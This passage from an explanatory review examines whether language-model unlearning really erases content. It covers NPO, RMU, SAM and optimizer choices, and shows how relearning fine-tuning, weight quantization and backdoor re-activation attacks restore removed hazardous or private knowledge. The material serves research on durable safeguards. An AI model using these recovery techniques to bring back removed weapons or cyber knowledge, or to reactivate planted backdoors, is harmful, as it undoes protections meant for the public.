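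Exposure was still only 2.8, and the loss was 1.26, when so little noise was added that ε was a billion, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee in practice. Much less noise than the theory requires may therefore be enough to stop known attacks, though it may not stop better ones.

The formal guarantee also holds after any later training that doesn't use the protected record, so fine-tuning could not bring back more about the record than the limit allows. Fading comes with no such guarantee, and Jagielski and colleagues warn against relying on it as a substitute.

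However, the limit applies to one record at a time. With an ε of 1, a single record can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 2.7, but ten records containing the same telephone number can together change it by a factor of about 22,000. A book quoted on thousands of web pages would get almost no protection.

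## Is removed content gone, or only silent?

Differential privacy has to be part of training from the start. A developer who finds unwanted content in a finished model and can give examples of it can use unlearning instead. Unlearning usually removes the content from the model's answers, but a little retraining often brings it back, even when the new data don't contain it. Several newer methods slow this return, though how well they seem to work depends heavily on how the tester retrains the model, including the choice of optimizer.

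### How unlearning works

Most methods use two sets of text: a forget set with the content to remove, and a retain set that represents what the model should keep. They minimize

forget loss + λ × retain loss

where λ balances the two goals. The retain loss is often the ordinary training loss, so the methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

In gradient ascent, the forget loss is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the forbidden text. This loss has no lower limit, so training can continue until it wrecks the model.

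Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces this risk by pushing less hard as the text becomes less likely. It treats the forbidden text as an answer that people rejected, and compares the model with a copy from before unlearning. In the version that Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

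2 × r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

Here r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability, and β sets how quickly the push weakens as r falls. At the start r is 1, so NPO pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. With a β of 1, it pushes about 2% as hard as gradient ascent once the text is 100 times less likely.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activity. For every token of forbidden text, it minimizes

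squared distance between the activity at a chosen layer and c × a random direction

where c sets the strength of the scrambling. The retain loss keeps the activity on other text close to what it was. When a prompt touches on the forbidden topic, the later layers then have little meaningful activity to work with.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Xiao and colleagues tested these methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for knowledge useful in building weapons or attacking computer systems. They followed a design by Deeb and Roger (2024):

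1. Take 203 questions about cybersecurity, each with three sentences that state the relevant fact, and make a Llama model with 8 billion weights unlearn all of them.
2. Fine-tune the unlearned model for 100 passes on the facts behind 80% of the questions.
3. Test it on the other 20%, and record the average probability that it gives to the right answer at the best stage of the retraining.

The two groups of facts share as little information as possible, so the retraining should not teach the model the answers it is tested on. If the model gives those answers again after retraining, they were probably still in the weights.

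The original model scored 57.6%, and guessing would score 25%. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 25.1%, NPO to 23.9% and RMU to 28.7%, so all three methods appeared to have worked. After retraining, the scores were 57.0%, 57.1% and 54.6%, respectively. The test group contains only about 40 questions, so a difference of two or three points means little, but retraining raised the scores by 26 to 33 points.

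Even a smaller amount of retraining can restore a good deal of what was removed. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest relearning raised the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU by 27 points on hazardous questions. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for such tests, retrains models on harmless text that does not contain the answers. All of these datasets partly reversed the unlearning, and those that overlapped more with the forgotten material reversed more of the unlearning.

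Retraining can bring back content that milder tests miss. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a model with 6 billion weights that had unlearned some material through gradient ascent. Rounding its weights, rewording the prompts, jailbreaking it and giving it relevant context did not restore the material, but retraining did.

### Whether fast relearning proves anything

A model might also relearn quickly because it is good at learning. A model that knows a lot of biology could pick up a missing fact in a few steps, even if unlearning had completely erased it. A relearning test therefore needs a control model that never trained on the content.

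A relearning attack can improve a network's performance on content it never learned. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports results for image classifiers trained without one of ten classes. At first, they recognized none of the test images from the missing class. After a relearning attack, they recognized between 12% and 54% of them, depending on the class. Without these classifiers as a control, a tester could have mistaken this kind of improvement for a surviving memory.

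For language models, the control is easiest to build when the facts are invented. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. They trained a Llama model with a billion weights on the full set, then had it unlearn a tenth of the data. They trained the control only on the other nine tenths. They then retrained the models on the full set.

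The score measures how much of an answer the model can reproduce exactly. A score of 0.75 means the model must be given the first quarter before it can reproduce the rest.

| Passes of retraining | Never trained on the content | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.137 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.255 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.404 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.820 | 0.999 |

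RMU had the lowest score before retraining and the highest afterwards, so most of the content must have remained in the weights. The evidence that NPO also left content there is weaker after one pass of retraining but clear after five. By the tenth pass, the control had also learned a good deal, so part of the rise in the other columns is new learning.

Leaving the forgotten facts out of the retraining avoids most of this problem. In a related test, Chen and colleagues retrained the models for one pass on the retained authors only. The control's score did not change. Gradient ascent had lowered its model's general usefulness score to zero, compared with 0.593 for the control. Retraining restored that score to 0.596 and raised the score on the forgotten authors from 0.033 to 0.392, so the damage had hidden the content along with everything else.

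Not every such comparison finds a remnant. *UNO* (2025) made image generators forget one kind of image, then retrained them on 20 examples of it. After retraining, generators that had forgotten a handwritten digit produced it less often than a control that had never seen it. With photographs of faces, the generators relearned the forgotten feature more readily than the control learned it. Each result comes from a single run.

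Training another large language model without knowledge of biology is expensive, so tests on real hazardous knowledge usually lack this control. Testing on questions held out from the retraining partly makes up for that, because even if the retraining repaired a damaged skill, such as answering multiple-choice questions, the model would still need the knowledge to choose correctly.

### Unlearning into a flat region

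If brief retraining reverses unlearning, a developer can try to leave the model where small weight changes have little effect. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as an opponent who can move the weights a distance of up to ρ. They minimize

worst forget loss within distance ρ + λ × retain loss

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) finds this worst point approximately. When ρ is small, this is close to adding a penalty of ρ times the length of the forget loss's gradient, so training favours weights where that loss changes slowly. A ρ of 0.01 worked well, while 0.001 helped little and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

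They applied this to NPO on a model with 7 billion weights, then retrained the model on a few examples from the forget set. The table gives the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions, where lower is better.

| Retraining | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, 1 pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, 3 passes | 63% | 41% |
| 40 examples, 1 pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, 1 pass | 63% | 55% |

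Plain NPO had nearly returned to the original model's accuracy after 40 examples. SAM clearly slowed the return, but lowered the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 2 points. Averaging the weights during unlearning worked almost as well as SAM after one pass over 20 examples (31%), but much less well after three passes (57%).

SAM also helped when the retraining used unrelated data, such as news or mathematics problems. In tests on Harry Potter books and BBC articles, retraining restored the exact wording more than knowledge of the contents. This difference would matter for privacy, because private text such as a telephone number is useful only if it is exact.

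Both versions of NPO considerably damaged the model, which scored 42% to 44% on MMLU, compared with 57% after RMU. RMU was less resistant to relearning than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only three layers, whereas retraining can change all of them.

### Less precise optimizers

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, kept the unlearning objectives the same and changed the optimizer. They ranked optimizers by how much information each uses. Sophia uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient, and Adam uses only the gradient. One-bit versions keep only the direction of each weight's step, up or down. At the bottom are zeroth-order methods, which never compute a gradient. They move all the weights slightly in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and compare the losses:

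estimated gradient = (loss at weights + μu − loss at weights − μu) ÷ 2μ × u

If μ is 0.01 and the losses are 2.03 and 2.01, the estimated slope in that direction is 1. Averaging over several random directions gives a rough gradient.

When the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, forgotten content returned most in the models unlearned with Sophia, followed by those unlearned with Adam, the one-bit methods and the zeroth-order method. The zeroth-order method also held up best against 100 steps of relearning, but the one-bit methods only occasionally did better than Adam on that test.

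The likely reason is similar to the one for SAM. On average, the zeroth-order estimate is the gradient of the loss averaged over nearby weights, so following it should lead to a region where small changes to the weights matter less. The researchers also tested models partway between the Adam solution and each of the others. Those between Adam and the one-bit solutions worked equally well, but those between Adam and the zeroth-order solution did not, so the zeroth-order method had apparently reached a different region.

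However, before any rounding or relearning, the zeroth-order method had removed less of the content and done more damage to what the model should keep. A damaged model may relearn slowly, so the damage could explain part of the method's apparent durability.

A hybrid method largely avoided the trade-off. It alternates 20 steps of Adam with 20 of the zeroth-order method, always ending with the latter. On the Harry Potter test, it initially removed more knowledge than Adam, preserved the model's usefulness, and resisted rounding and relearning better than SAM. Increasing the share of Adam steps made the forgetting less durable, and reducing it slightly weakened the initial forgetting. On hazardous biology questions, the zeroth-order method alone withstood the longest retraining better than the hybrid did.

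### Changes that retraining reverses first

Xiao and colleagues found that the benefits of SAM were inconsistent. They suggest that it matters more which parts of the network's internal activity the unlearning changes. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation in a layer's activity. They carry features that many texts share, while details of particular texts lie in the many minor directions. Standard unlearning changed mostly the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change.

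From a simplified model of training, they derive

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−k × variance × steps)

where k is a constant and the variance is that of the activity along one direction. Suppose the retraining lasts long enough to reverse 95% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it would reverse only about 3%.

Their method therefore removes the average activity and the most dominant directions before computing the forget loss, so only the minor components are left to change. They tested it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain layers unlike the originals. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes common directions from each weight update. The table shows accuracy on held-out cybersecurity questions after relearning.

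| Unlearning method | Alone | With SAM | With minor components |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 57.1% | 57.7% | – |
| RMU | 54.6% | 53.5% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
| RMU and CIR | 50.5% | 49.2% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 37.2% | 28.5% | 31.6% |

SAM did not help NPO here, although it had helped considerably in Fan and colleagues' test. The length of the retraining may explain the difference, because a flat region can delay the return of the content without preventing it. Fan and colleagues used at most 60 examples in one pass, or 20 in three, whereas Xiao and colleagues made 100 passes.

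Yet SAM also produced the best result in the table. On the biology questions, adding SAM to the same combination slightly worsened the result, from 29.7% to 31.4%, while adding the minor-component method improved it to 26.4%. The minor-component method is therefore more consistent than SAM, but its gain on these questions was small without CIR.

A further check supports the explanation. The researchers always removed 32 directions but varied which ones. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when they removed the dominant directions, 36.9% for directions from the middle of the range and 37.6% for random ones. However, they chose the number of directions partly by looking at accuracy after relearning, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

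### The tester's optimizer

Unlearning can also look durable in a test because the retraining was too weak. Chen and colleagues retrained the same unlearned models with several optimizers at a learning rate of 0.0001. With plain gradient descent (SGD), the RMU model's score stayed at 0.035, so the content appeared to be gone. The score rose to 0.134 with AdamW and 0.597 with Adagrad, both of which rescale gradients.

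AdamW did much better at a learning rate of 0.00002, where it raised the score to 0.611, than at 0.0001, where it damaged the model so much that hardly anything could return. At 0.000005 it recovered almost nothing. Conclusions about RMU could therefore vary widely with the learning rate tested.

SGD may still be able to recover forgotten content, but it would probably need a much higher learning rate, which the study did not try. AdamW rescales gradients, so its steps can be far longer at the same learning rate. If a weight's gradient is 0.001, SGD at a learning rate of 0.0001 moves it by 0.0000001, but AdamW moves it by up to about 0.0001, a thousand times as far. Chen and colleagues reasonably discard any setting in which none of the unlearned models recovers much, since it can't be used to tell which of them is durable.

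Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, report a method that does better against one optimizer than another. It also uses an unusually direct form of weight decay. At each step, besides the usual forget and retain gradients, it applies

new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × a fresh random starting value

If α is 0.99, half of the old weight is gone after 69 steps. The random values largely cancel out because they are new at every step. A calculation from this rule puts their combined spread at only about 7% of the usual spread of starting weights, so the process acts mainly as very strong decay. The retain gradients have to keep rebuilding whatever the model still needs.

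Tran and Woo measure how slowly a model relearns by adding up its remaining error over all the retraining steps. Image classifiers treated with their method relearned slowly when retrained with gradient descent, and kept their accuracy. They then applied the method to an image generator, on top of two existing methods for stopping it from producing nude images, and retrained the generator with Adam. Adding both decay with noise and gradient ascent lowered this measure by about 4% for one existing method and 5% for the other, so the content came back slightly faster, even though the generator had produced fewer nude images before retraining. Both the task and the optimizer had changed, so the experiment does not establish that Adam was the cause.

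### Predicting what will return

Relearning tests are slow, and there is always another setting to try. Chen and colleagues propose a score that a developer can calculate without retraining. It depends on whether unlearning changed the weights that matter for the forgotten content and left the other weights unchanged.

For each weight, they record how active its input is on the forgotten data and on the retained data, and calculate

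forget importance = size of weight × activity on forgotten data ÷ activity on retained data

retain importance = size of weight × activity on retained data ÷ activity on forgotten data

A weight of 0.5 with an activity of 4 on forgotten data and 1 on retained data has a forget importance of 2 and a retain importance of 0.125. The alignment gap is then

similarity(forget importance, squared weight changes) − similarity(retain importance, squared weight changes)

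where similarity is the cosine similarity over all the weights.

Gradients from ordinary data cannot change a weight whose input is silent on those data. This protects an edit that removes content, just as it protects a backdoor in silent neurons. The protection weakens if the attacker has some of the forgotten data, because those data make the inputs active again.

In a test on 30 unlearned models, with an attacker who had the forgotten data, the score's rank correlation with the amount of content recovered was −0.78, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. An earlier predictor, the total distance that unlearning had moved the weights, had a correlation of only −0.36. Distance can be badly misleading. For example, random noise moved a model almost as far as a successful method did, but lowered its accuracy on the forbidden questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%,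 so there was little for relearning to restore.

The alignment gap separates broad types of method better than it ranks similar ones. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all spread small changes over many weights and score close to zero.

Chen and colleagues also used the principle to prune the model, setting 3% of the weights in its MLP layers to zero. They favoured large weights that mattered for the forgotten authors and not for the others. After one pass of retraining on the full data, the pruned model scored 0.120 on the forgotten authors, compared with 0.461 for RMU. Pruning cut general usefulness from about 0.59 to 0.41, but the pruned models also recovered less than RMU models with similar usefulness. Pruning had still not erased the content, because after ten passes the pruned model's score was 0.752, about twice that of the control that had never seen the authors.

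### Content that returns when weights are rounded

Developers often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights, to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that this alone can reverse unlearning. In one case, rounding raised the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that the model retained to about 89%.

The content's return after rounding is unusually good evidence that it was suppressed. Rounding uses no training data, so the model cannot have relearned the content, and the objection about general ability does not apply.

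*QUAIL* (2026) explains the return by the width of the rounding steps. With N bits, the step is

(largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ 2^N

Quantizing weights between −0.4 and 0.4 to 4 bits rounds them to values 0.05 apart. If unlearning moves a weight by 0.00001 in the same direction at each of 50 steps, the weight moves 0.0005 in total, and its old and new values round to the same number about 99% of the time. With 8 bits, the rounded values are about 0.003 apart, and the old and new values round to the same number about 84% of the time.

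This may not be the whole explanation. The 1% of weights that change move by 0.05, a hundred times as far as unlearning moved them, so the average change stays about the same. Rounding also adds an error to nearly every weight, and these errors might disrupt a fragile suppression of knowledge more than the knowledge itself.

Lang and colleagues found another sign that rounding reverses the unlearning itself. On the material that unlearning was meant to leave intact, rounding lowered the original model's score but raised the unlearned models' scores. They also cite earlier evidence that unlearning with a higher learning rate is more resistant to rounding, which fits the idea that larger weight changes are harder to round away.

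### Poisoned data and purified networks

A developer who has found the poisoned examples could use unlearning against a backdoor. Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, name poisoned data as one use for their method, which also handles wrong labels. Its forget loss is

loss on the corrected examples − loss on the original examples

If a photograph of a dog contains a trigger and is labelled "cat", the method would teach the network to answer "dog" and stop answering "cat". To save computation, it updates only a subset of the weights, chosen using the curvature of the loss. It requires examples of the poisoned data, which most developers facing a backdoor do not have.

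Most work on image backdoors instead tests purified networks, meaning backdoored networks that have been through a removal method. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) finds that the original backdoor still exists in such networks, and searches for an altered trigger that activates it again. An attacker can find this trigger with full access to the network, by querying it and reading its scores, or by practising on networks they have purified themselves. The attack does not change the weights, so retraining cannot have restored the backdoor.

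Searching for image changes that reactivate a backdoor also requires a control, because a well-chosen change can fool a network that never had a backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that changes optimized to reactivate a backdoor also worked on a clean network. It therefore penalized any effect on the clean network, to favour changes that depend on the backdoor. The resulting changes could still reactivate backdoors, including in networks purified by methods other than the one used in the search.

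Retraining the cleaned model on a few poisoned examples is a harsher test. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) did this with LLaVA, a model with 7 billion weights that answers questions about images. After fine-pruning or another pruning method, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate. Models cleaned with the paper's own method, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor had taken over, resisted this retraining considerably longer.

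The comparison did not include a model that had never been poisoned, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor those 50 examples restored and how much they created. A handful of poisoned images can be enough to plant a backdoor in a small classifier. The relearning test after super-fine-tuning is more convincing on this point because it included a clean network.
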